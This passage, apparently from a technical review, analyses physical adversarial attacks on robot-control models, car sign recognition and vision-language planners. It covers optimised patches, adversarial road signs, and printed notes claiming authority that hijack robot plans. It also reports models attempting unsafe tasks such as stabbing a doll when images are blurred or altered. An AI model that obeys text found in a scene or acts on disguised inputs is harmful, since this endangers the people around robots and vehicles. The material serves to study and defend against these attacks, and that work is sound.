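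DURA also counts every failed task as a success for the attack. The robots failed 39.5% of tasks with an ordinary, unoptimised picture in view, so the optimisation accounts for about 40 points of the 79.3%. The paper's separate measure of control, how often the robot made the movement the attacker chose, is more informative. For attackers who saw only the model's outputs, this averaged 67.3% of steps, compared with 25.0% without a patch.

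The shared heading has caused some confusion about why the results are weaker in the "Physical" columns of *When Robots Obey the Patch*. The paper attributes this partly to the way real robots smooth their movements and compensate mechanically for errors. That cannot explain the difference between the two sets of columns, because neither involved a real robot.

### How much the trial counts can show

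A success rate from 15 trials is only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying rate and works reasonably well for small samples. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Physical test | What counted | Result | 95% interval |
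|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e arm, three tasks | Attack success, as reported | about 43 of 100 | 34–53% |
| ROKAE arm, bottle into pot | Any failure | 44 of 50 | 76–94% |
| ROKAE arm, tiger between bowls | Any failure | 46 of 50 | 81–97% |
| Franka arm, flat TRAP patch | Attacker's task | 5 of 15 | 15–58% |
| Franka arm, cloth optimised by pixel | Attacker's task | 19 of 50 | 26–52% |
| Franka arm, smoother cloth | Attacker's task | 17 of 50 | 22–48% |
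| SO-101 arm, TRACO patch | Attacker's task | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| SO-101 arm, patch from recordings | Attacker's task | 4 of 15 | 11–52% |
| Black-box test, three tasks | Any failure | 9 of 9 | 70–100% |

The top of the range for TRAP's flat patch is 58%, which is below the simulated 75.84%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, although the size of the drop is very uncertain. The data do not show whether the results for the flat patch and the two cloths really differ from one another.

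TRACO's advantage on the real arm could easily be chance. If the two patches were equally good, 12 successes in 30 trials would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 4 about 26% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take some 50 to 60 trials with each patch. However, the simulated results for the same type of policy also favour TRACO, by 50.8% to 36.0% on familiar layouts, so the advantage may well be real.

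These intervals also leave out an important source of uncertainty, the variation between prints made with the same method. Fifteen trials with one print measure only how well that print works. Optimising again from a different random start can produce a better or worse pattern, as Liu and colleagues found with their simulated tablecloth. To compare two methods, testing several independently optimised prints from each a few times would be more useful than testing one print from each many times. Trials on the same afternoon also share the same lamp and camera position, so they are less independent than the formula assumes.

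### Separating the camera, the model and the control loop

A printed patch may fail because of the camera pipeline, a difference between models, or the control loop, where wrong outputs may not combine to produce the result the attacker wanted.

The table shows how much the choice of model alone can affect simulated robots' average success rates under the patches from *When Robots Obey the Patch*. All the patches were optimised on versions of OpenVLA.

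| Model tested | No patch | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four versions | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on each suite separately | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patches almost completely disabled OpenVLA but lowered π0's success by less than 10 points. Someone who printed one and tested it only on a robot running π0 might blame the printer or the camera for the patch's failure, even though the digital version had also failed against π0.

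Targeted attacks seem especially sensitive to a change of model. In simulation, TRAP's success rate fell from 48.05% to 18.39% when Huang and colleagues moved a patch from one version of the model MolmoAct to another. The success rate of Ye and colleagues' strongest patches against InstructVLA fell from 72.8% to 12.0% on a version that skips the reasoning step and receives the robot's joint state. But in the physical tests of TRAP and TRACO, the attackers had access to the target model, so transfer between models probably explains little of the failure.

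The user's choice of words can have a similar effect, which camera augmentation cannot address. When Huang and colleagues rephrased the instruction, for example from "pick orange" to "grasp the orange", TRAP's success rate on InstructVLA fell from 67.4% to 25.1%, while on MolmoAct it hardly changed. The main physical tests of TRAP and TRACO kept the instruction fixed, so they may overstate how often an attack would succeed when users phrase their requests differently.

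The robot's control loop can strengthen or weaken an attack. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the patch usually turned the arm's direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees in the first image after the patch appeared. A patch optimised on 30 images made the robot fail 90.7% of tasks in the Object suite but only 73.8% in the Spatial suite. They attribute the lower figure to the Spatial suite's short, tightly constrained movements, which allow the robot to correct small deviations before the task ends.

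Final success rates cannot separate these causes, but TRAP's count of altered reasoning steps partly can. The pattern altered the robot's reasoning at least briefly when seen through the camera in 13 of 15 trials, so eight of the ten failures must have come from how consistently the pattern worked or from what the robot did afterwards.

Anyone testing their own robot can separate the causes more fully by replaying the recorded images. To test the camera pipeline, they can run the model used in the optimisation on photographs of the printed patch, and then on clean photographs from the same positions with the digital pattern inserted. If only the digital pattern works, the problem lies in the printing, light or camera. Running the photographs of the printed patch through the robot's own model then tests whether the attack transfers to that model. If the robot's model makes the intended errors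 but the robot still does not do what the attacker wanted, the cause lies in the control loop. These tests require logging the camera images, model outputs and arm positions from every trial, including failed attacks.

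## Road-sign experiments and tests on cars in use

Researchers have tested adversarial road signs for longer than adversarial patterns for robot arms, on systems ranging from classifiers alone to cars on sale. The geometry is fairly simple, since a sign is flat and rigid and a car approaches it along a predictable path. Results still differ greatly between systems, because a car processes many images of a sign before it has to react.

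### The 2017 dispute

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving camera defeats adversarial signs, because a pattern that works at one distance fails at others. They altered photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, each of which optimised the pattern for a single digital image. They then printed 100 signs of each kind on office paper, photographed them from two distances and ran the photographs through YOLO, an object detector, which has to find objects in a whole scene as well as label them.

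| Printed sign | Signs found at 0.5 m | Signs found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS optimiser | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones, but it missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to show any effect. However, patterns made with the one-step method against a separate sign classifier worked better at the longer distance. YOLO found 47% of the signs with these patterns at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres. The researchers attribute this to the coarser patterns, which remain visible from farther away.

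They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely misread the printed signs. In the one error they describe, it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most views.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised each pattern over real photographs of a sign at various distances, angles and light levels, and added synthetic crops, brightness changes and spatial distortions. They used photographs because synthetic changes can miss subtle physical effects, but they did not test a pattern optimised without photographs.

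The researchers tested the printed patterns on two small classifiers, one trained on US signs and the other mainly on German ones. The stationary test used 15 camera positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. In the driving test, a car approached from about 76 metres at up to 32 km/h, and the researchers classified every tenth frame. The figures measure how often the classifier read the stop sign as the speed limit sign the researchers had chosen.

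| Pattern | Classifier | Stationary photographs | Frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

A majority vote over frames would not have helped here. But the two groups had studied different tasks. Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, so their classifiers only had to name it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published photographs and found altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones.

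They also pointed out in their reply that cropping removes much of the camera variation. For a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a stop sign 76 cm wide measures about 750 pixels at 1.5 metres and 93 at 12 metres. The classifiers took 32-by-32-pixel inputs, so both views are the same size after cropping and shrinking. Viewing the sign at a 60-degree angle halves its width in the image, but stretching the crop back into a square mostly undoes that.

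Eykholt and colleagues also tried less careful cropping that kept most of the sign in the picture. The abstract stickers then produced the chosen label in 70% and 60% of cases for the two classifiers, respectively, and some wrong label in 90% and 100%. The patterns therefore tolerated some cropping error, but the experiment did not test whether a detector would find the sign.

### Signs optimised against detectors

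The sceptics then built a detector attack themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), optimising patterns over frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs. The patterns worked digitally on new videos, but only the most heavily altered of three printed designs had a clear effect. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller ordinary sign. It detected the altered sign in only 16% of far and medium frames combined, but in 81% of near ones, so a car would probably have recognised the sign, but late.

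Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, found that their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture. After they added random positions and rotations to the optimisation, YOLO v2 missed a sign covered by a poster in 85.6% of indoor frames and 72.5% of outdoor ones. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the optimisation, missed the poster-covered sign in 85.9% of indoor frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones. These transfer figures are hard to interpret because the software discarded any detection below 80% confidence, which makes misses more likely, and the paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign.

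*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly, using EOT with random shifts, rotations and sizes. The team printed three strongly altered stop signs and photographed each from 15 indoor positions. The detector labelled one sign "person", as intended, in 87% of its photographs. At 60 degrees it recognised all three as stop signs, which Chen and colleagues attribute to not having simulated tilt. The evidence for this is weak, because each sign was photographed only once at that angle.

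In their stronger test, they drove towards the signs in a car park at 8 to 24 km/h, with a real stop sign alongside as a control. The detector found the real sign in every frame but recognised the altered ones as stop signs in only one of 1,217 frames. In about 70% of the frames, it detected nothing where the altered sign stood. A printed sign can therefore defeat a known detector for almost a whole approach, which Lu and colleagues had doubted.

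Knowing the detector helped the attackers greatly. Chen and colleagues ran the indoor photographs of their untargeted sign through seven other detectors. Six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found one in 12. Even against the known detector, simulation alone was often not enough. In *Talk Proposal* (2019), the *ShapeShifter* researchers report that they often had to go back and forth between designing, printing and testing.

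### How ambient light limits a projected pattern

Lovisotto and colleagues projected patterns onto a stop sign instead of printing them. They modelled how the sign and camera changed the projected colours, based on measurements, and used this model to optimise the pattern over simulated views. Indoors, they filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side, with a new pattern for each level of room light. The table gives the share of frames in which each system failed to recognise the sign.

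| System | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 detector | 100% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN detector | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| Classifier for German signs | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |
| Classifier for US signs | 100% | 100% | 57.5% |

A clear sunset gives roughly 400 lux and a sunny day about 18,000. The decline occurred because the projector could not produce enough contrast against brighter surroundings. Augmentation was not the cause, since the optimiser was given the light level each time.

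The researchers then reused the patterns from the indoor test while driving towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, when the light level was about 120 lux. Between 18 and 7 metres away, both classifiers failed in every frame and both detectors failed in more than 77%. This is good evidence that the patterns transfer from one dim place to another, but it doesn't show whether they work in daylight.

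Two studies from 2026 also tested classifiers instead of complete cars. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, displayed patterns in near-infrared light, which people cannot see. They report high success rates against 12 models, at distances of up to 20 metres and in varying light. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test of the Eykholt group's sticker method on a speed-limit sign. Four ordinary classifiers, each given photographs from four distances, classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The farthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres, which a car at 40 km/h covers in 0.4 seconds.

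### Tests on cars on sale

An attack on a self-driving car matters if it makes the car miss a stop or brake for a sign that does not exist. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) proposes testing attacks on the whole driving system, including tracking, planning and control, and measuring results such as collision rates. It tests three existing attacks on four detectors this way and identifies limitations that keep the attacks from affecting the whole system. It also proposes an attack designed around the whole system, so the weakness of earlier attacks does not mean that cars are immune.

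*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that signs made with random augmentation consistently fooled one commercial sign-reading system in real driving. To find out how general such results are, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector: the Eykholt group's RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They made each pattern using two publicly available detectors and printed it for stop signs and speed-limit signs. Not every car reads both signs, so this gave 30 combinations, each tested in three drives.

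The car displayed the correct sign every time in 28 combinations and failed every time in the other two, so the attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Both successes involved stop signs on the same car, and the same attacks had no effect on that car's reading of speed limits.

The two averages measure different things, since the original papers counted frames and Wang and colleagues counted what the dashboard displayed. Three runs are too few to rule out an unreliable attack, because one that works half the time will fail three times in a row in 12.5% of cases. The researchers also drove at only 8 km/h for safety, which gave the cars far more time than usual to recognise each sign.

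### How a car can recover from missed frames

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars store signs they have detected. They showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for at most about three seconds, so at 40 km/h a tracker that loses a sign at 50 metres would drop it about 17 metres before the car arrives. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks harder but that carefully made patterns can still succeed.

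With a lasting memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could store it. An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign needs only one such moment. If the approach contains $m$ independent moments, the chances of success are

$$P_{\mathrm{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j,\qquad P_{\mathrm{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the chance of hiding the real sign at moment $j$ and $a_j$ is the chance of producing a false one. With five moments and a 50% chance at each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign appears 97% of the time. The poster that YOLO v2 missed in 72.5% of outdoor frames would win most majority votes. Against a car with memory and five such moments, it would succeed about 20% of the time.

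Wang and colleagues applied this model to printed stop signs they had filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table covers attacks in which the attacker knows the detector.

| Attack | Average share of frames with the sign hidden | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The estimates depend heavily on how long a car must see a sign before storing it. Wang and colleagues displayed signs for no less than one second, so they averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. With the RP2 figures and a speed of 40 km/h, the formula gives a success rate of about 11% if storage takes one second and 1% if it takes half a second. The formula also assumes that a pattern's success at one moment is independent of its success at others. If a pattern tends to work either throughout an approach or not at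 all, its real success rate will be higher than the calculated one.

The car's speed also affects whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a pattern has an 80% chance of hiding a sign in each second. It would keep the sign hidden over the last 30 metres about 55% of the time at 40 km/h, but only 5% of the time at 8 km/h. If this model is right, the slow tests on real cars may understate how well hiding attacks work at normal speed.

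If a car's map lists a stop sign, the car can slow down for it even if the camera never recognises it. A map can also help the car reject a false sign, but it doesn't help with temporary signs or recent changes to the road.

A car must recognise a stop sign while it still has room to brake. From 40 km/h, a gentle stop at 3 m/s² takes about 21 metres and a hard stop at 7 m/s² about 9 metres, not counting the delay before braking. RP2 hid the stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car travelling at 40 km/h that first recognised the sign at 8 metres could not stop in time, even though the attack would count as a failure under the memory model. The same delay would matter much less for a speed-limit sign, because the new limit applies only once the car has passed it.

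False signs are the clearest case where a brief error can matter, because the memory that protects a car against attacks that hide real signs also preserves a false detection. Wang and colleagues estimate that SIB's version of this attack has a success rate of 87.6% when the attacker knows the detector and 64.2% on average against six other detectors. They did not test it on the four cars. Its consequences would also depend on whether a car only displays the false sign or brakes for it.

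### Why the causes are hard to identify

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs may be a major reason why most attacks failed, but their results show that it cannot be the only one. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and both successful attacks were on a car that remembered stop signs. These cars must also differ in some other way, such as the camera, the detection model or the confidence the model requires.

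The failures on cars are unlikely to be due to poor copies of the attacks. The original researchers had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three methods. On the detectors from the original papers, the rebuilt versions hid signs 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. In each failure on a car, the camera may have failed to capture the pattern, the pattern may not have transferred to the car's model, or it may have worked in most frames until the car got one clear view of the sign and stored it in memory.

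The dashboard display does not show which of these cases occurred. The cars that read speed limits display the new limit only as they pass the sign, so an observer cannot tell whether the car recognised it at 40 metres or at 5. Separating the causes would require the replay tests described earlier for robot arms. A manufacturer can log the camera images and model outputs needed for these tests, but an outside tester usually has access to neither. A software update may also change the model or the memory rule, so a result for one software version may not hold for the next.

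## Printed words and altered images on robots run by general-purpose models

A general-purpose vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Some engineers now use these models to plan for robots and vehicles, and ordinary software turns the output into movements. Because the models can read text in images, a sign in front of the camera can influence them through the meaning of its words, without any optimised texture. Security researchers call this physical prompt injection because the attacker adds an instruction to the physical scene.

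### Signs for a drone, a road and a small car

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used a language model to propose short phrases and tried them on the model under attack. A second search then chose a phrase and the colours of its letters and background. The attacker sees only the target's answers but knows the standing instructions it receives. In essence, the search maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(p,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i^{t}\right]$$

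where $\pi$ is the choice of phrase and colours, $g$ places the sign in image $I_i$, $f$ is the model with its instructions $p$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. Like EOT, this rewards a design that works across many views. But the views are a fixed set of images, not random distortions of one image, and the search needs no gradient.

The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly released InternVL2.5. In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs. In the driving task, the model chose a car's next action based on real street photographs with the sign added digitally. In the tracking task, the model had to decide whether a car seen from the air belonged to a particular police department. For the physical test, the researchers printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car while another vehicle blocked its path.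 The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's choice. The first three rows cover images not used in the search.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving, real photographs with digital signs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking, simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
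| Small car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, printed sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the landing images used in the search, GPT-4o's rate was 72.75%. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) reports 68.1% for drone landing. In a separate flight simulator test, the drone landed on the safe roof in every run without the sign and went to the hazardous one in 92% of runs with it.

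The printed signs worked about as well as the digital ones, although the photographs varied in lighting, position and distortion. These results do not measure a sim-to-real gap, because the tasks differed and Burbano and colleagues give no digital success rate for the signs they printed. In the condition without an attack, they also removed the objects that carried the signs, so the test has no blank-sign control. Still, GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the words mattered. In one case, its output included a warning that the car might collide if it moved forward, followed by an instruction to proceed that cited the sign.

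When the researchers designed a separate sign for each landing image, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose to 84.35% on those images but was only 48.44% on new ones. The sign designed for many images did worse on the original images and much better on new ones. Changing the rotation range produced the same trade-off for optimised patches. However, the variation between images in this study came from simulated drone positions, and the study did not compare signs made with and without random scaling, tilt or colour jitter.

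### What limits a readable sign

EOT optimises a pattern to tolerate printing, distance and resizing. Text already has much of that tolerance because the model has learned to read letters in many typefaces, colours and lighting conditions. A printer that darkens everything by 30 levels out of 255 may ruin a patch that depends on exact colours, but black letters on white paper would still have a contrast of about 225 levels.

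The printed letters must stay readable, and they shrink in the camera image with distance and tilt. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs letters 10 pixels high and the camera has a focal length of 300 pixels. Letters 5 cm high are then readable from up to 1.5 metres away when the sheet faces the camera, and from up to 0.75 metres at a 60-degree tilt. If software shrinks the frame from 640 to 224 pixels wide before the model receives it, the 1.5-metre limit falls to about half a metre.

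Text also takes up a lot of room. If each letter takes 7 or 8 pixels, the 20 cm sheet from the earlier example fits about ten letters per line in the full frame, where it is 75 pixels wide, and three in the shrunken frame, where it is 26 pixels wide. A robot whose model receives only small images may therefore be hard to influence with a sentence on a small sheet, even if an optimised patch of the same size affects it.

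Blur and low contrast tighten these limits. A letter 10 pixels high has strokes about 2 pixels wide, so the 4.5-pixel motion blur calculated earlier for a wrist camera would remove most of the contrast from strokes that run across the motion. Letters 40 pixels high would remain clear.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested printed text with a camera-equipped ground vehicle. They report success rates above 80% under changes in distance, text rotation, lighting and motion blur. The attacker, who does not know what the user will ask and cannot query the deployed system, selects phrases in advance that models tend to recognise and act on. This is good evidence that readable text can still work when captured by a camera, without pixel-level optimisation, though it does not show that all readable text will work.

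Burbano and colleagues tested parts of their method separately and found that the choice of words and colours also matters. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words but optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. Well-chosen phrases in plain colours reached 25.5%, and the full method reached 72.75%. The gap between the last two figures may overstate the value of optimising colour, because the plain-colour test used every phrase on the list while the full method could use the best one. In aerial tracking, signs in plain colours succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 92% for the full method.

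They also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task, with full access to another model, LLaVA-1.6. The patch raised the rate from 0% to 10% when it covered 5.5% of the image, and to 40% when it covered 64%. These results are weak, but they don't establish that printed words beat patches on the same robot, because the model was different and the optimisation targeted only its final answer, not the reasoning before it. The optimised patches on VLA models described earlier did far better with small areas.

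### Twenty notes beside a robot arm

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) distinguished reading a note from obeying it, using a task in which a robot arm had to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. They printed 20 notes, laid each one at the same place on the table, and photographed the scene from above in three layouts. Three models then received the photographs with one of three commands and wrote plans for the arm, but the researchers did not run the plans.

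The notes fell into four groups: general labels for places or baskets, replacements for the sorting rule, messages that claimed official authority, and direct contradictions of the command. An attack succeeded if the plan matched what the note was designed to cause. Each group's rate below is an average over the three commands.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
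| General label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacement rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claimed authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A neutral, friendly note had no effect in any trial, so the presence of printed paper does not explain the results. Notes that gave a replacement rule worked only when the operator's command itself stated a sorting rule that the note could override. Gemini then followed the note in 38% of trials, GPT-4o in 20% and Qwen in 6%.

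The study's 5,670 trials provide much less independent evidence than 5,670 different tests would. The study showed each model 60 different photographs with attack notes, combined each photograph with three commands, and ran every combination ten times at the setting that makes the model's answers most repeatable. It also provides little evidence about camera variation, because the notes did not change position, nothing covered them, and the camera stayed overhead.

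A keyword search found that the models' explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly followed the notes, and that Qwen resisted mainly because it attended less to text. Their figures suggest a different reading of Qwen, which often left the note unmentioned but, when it did mention one, rejected it at a far higher rate than the other two models did. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks on it, or about 345 trials, and followed it in only about 90. Gemini rejected the note in about 376 trials and followed it in about 529, while GPT-4o rejected it in about 147 and followed it in about 486.

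They tested three mitigations on all 20 notes:

| Mitigation | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second call that checks the plan against the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Software that finds and covers text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction adds almost no computation, but GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time under the most detailed command. The second check requires another model call for every plan. Covering text stopped every attack, and none of the three mitigations reduced performance on the sorting task, but that task requires no reading. A robot that handles medicines or finds warehouse shelves by their labels needs the text that the software would cover. Every test note also lay flat in the same place, so it is unclear whether the text detector would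 find a creased or slanted note that the model could still read.

### When the camera images lose detail

A robot can also behave unsafely because its images no longer show what makes a task dangerous. In November 2026, Robocurve, a company that tests robots, published an experiment called RoboSpoof. Antipov (2026) reports in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* that five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns controlling a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The researchers gave each model five instructions that it should have refused, such as pouring water into a toaster or stabbing an object that was in fact a baby doll.

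The models received the original images, blurred images, or images in which software had disguised the dangerous objects. The doll became an apple and the toaster a saucepan, while the real objects stayed where they were. ASCII (2026) gives the number of trials in which a model attempted the task:

| Images | Unsafe attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
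| Altered | 291 of 300 | 97% |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon attempted the unsafe action least often, in 45% of blurred trials and 85% of altered ones. Those percentages imply that the other four models attempted it in all 240 of their altered trials. A separate AI model judged the attempts. The containers were empty and the socket had no power, so the figures measure how often the models made unsafe decisions, not how often anyone would be hurt.

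The altered images and the blurred ones test different weaknesses. A model that accepts an instruction to stab what looks like an apple has made a reasonable decision from false information. With a blurred image, the model could have detected that it could not identify the object and stopped. Antipov reports that the researchers want robots to stop in such cases even when the user tells them to continue.

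The RoboSpoof researchers changed the images digitally, after the cameras had recorded them, so the study provides no evidence that a printed object can still affect a robot when seen through its camera. They also supplied the dangerous instructions themselves. RoboSpoof did not test a dirty lens, which could produce a similar blur, or the attacks described in *Phantom Menace* (2025), which disturb a robot's cameras with lasers or electromagnetic interference.

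### A control for degraded images

The blurred images contained no adversarial content but still raised the unsafe rate by 61 percentage points, compared with 70 for the altered images. Someone studying adversarial patterns who compared only the original and altered images might credit the whole increase to the disguise, when hiding the evidence of danger produced most of it.

A degradation control addresses this problem. Let $r_0$ be the failure rate with normal images, $r_d$ the rate with equally degraded images that contain no adversarial content, and $r_a$ the rate under attack. Then

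$$r_a-r_0=(r_d-r_0)+(r_a-r_d)$$

and only the second bracket measures what the adversarial content adds. In RoboSpoof that bracket would be 9 points, but the blur was not a matched control. The altered images were not equally blurred, and the researchers did not replace the objects with meaningless shapes.

Burbano and colleagues' rain test shows why tests of simulated camera variation need a control without the attacker's sign. When they added rain to images that already contained their signs, InternVL's rate of choosing the attacker's answer rose from 52.2% to 62.5% in the landing task and from 66.5% to 76.5% in the tracking task. The rain probably did not make the signs easier to read. It may have made InternVL choose wrongly more often even without a sign, but they report no rate for rainy images without one.

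The baseline rate of harmful behaviour can be high even without rain or an attacker. In Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues' *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Claude models that controlled a simulated robot often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these situations to expose failures, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. A very high baseline also leaves little room for an attack to increase the rate. In an earlier Robocurve test with unaltered images, described in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, two leading models attempted 158 of 160 dangerous tasks that did not involve a doll.

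For a printed patch, the plain and random sheets used in earlier experiments control for the effect of an unfamiliar object in the scene. They control for image degradation only if they change the rest of the image as much as the patch does. If a pale patch makes automatic exposure darken the whole image by 30%, the control sheet needs to have the same size, brightness and position. If the researchers also blur or compress the camera images, they need to run the robot with the control sheet in view and the same blur or compression applied.

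## Tests of defences: transforming inputs, training on augmented images and checking consistency

Many defences use the same image changes as the attacks. A defender can compress, blur or randomly resize each camera image before the model receives it, to try to destroy an adversarial pattern. A defender can also train the model on altered images so that it tolerates them. Other defences check whether the model's outputs agree with something a patch cannot change, such as the user's instruction or the robot's joint positions.

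### Compression, resizing and noise

Suppose a defender applies a random transformation $r$, drawn from a distribution $R$, to every camera image. An attacker who knows this can include $r$ in the EOT average:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t\sim T,\,r\sim R}\left[S\left(r(A(t(p),x))\right)\right]$$

where $A$ pastes the transformed patch $t(p)$ into scene $x$, as before, and $S$ measures the attack's success on the resulting image. The defence then acts as one more stage of the camera pipeline. Even an attacker who has never heard of the defence may have covered it already. A patch that works at both 0.8 and 1.6 metres has to tolerate a halving of its size, so it will probably survive a random resize of 10%.

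These operations also do little to strong, coarse patterns. Reducing each colour channel to 3 bits leaves 8 possible values about 36 levels apart, so rounding moves a value by at most about 18 levels. That can erase a change of 4 levels, but areas with values of 40 and 200 stay far apart. JPEG compression at quality 10 out of 100 discards most of the detail within each block of 8 by 8 pixels, but with the standard tables it keeps the block's average brightness to within about 5 levels. An operation harsh enough to remove large areas of contrast would also remove much of what the robot needs to see.

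*Hidden in Plain Sight* tests compression, reduced bit depth and random noise as defences against DURA, its attack with natural-looking patches. Under the strongest compression (quality 10), simulated robots still failed 90% of tasks when running OpenVLA and 100% when running π0-FAST, a version of π0 that encodes movements differently. With reduced bit depth or noise, the failure rates were 98 to 100%. Without a patch or a defence, OpenVLA failed 23% of tasks and π0-FAST failed 14%.

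The comparison lacks a control with compressed images and no patch. Compression may cause failures by itself, so the failure rate alone doesn't show whether the patch misled the robot or the robot could no longer see the task. An ordinary picture instead of the adversarial patch had also raised failures to 39.5% and 20.8% without any compression. The share of steps in which the robot made the attacker's chosen movement is better evidence. It stayed close to its undefended level in most tests and fell furthest with the strongest compression and with 3-bit colour, mainly on OpenVLA.

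The patches had apparently not been optimised to survive these defences. DURA varies the patch's pose and position during optimisation, but its published method includes no compression or added noise. Its image generator produces smoother patches than earlier attacks did, which may explain why its patches survived. The tests did not include random resizing.

### Training on corrupted images

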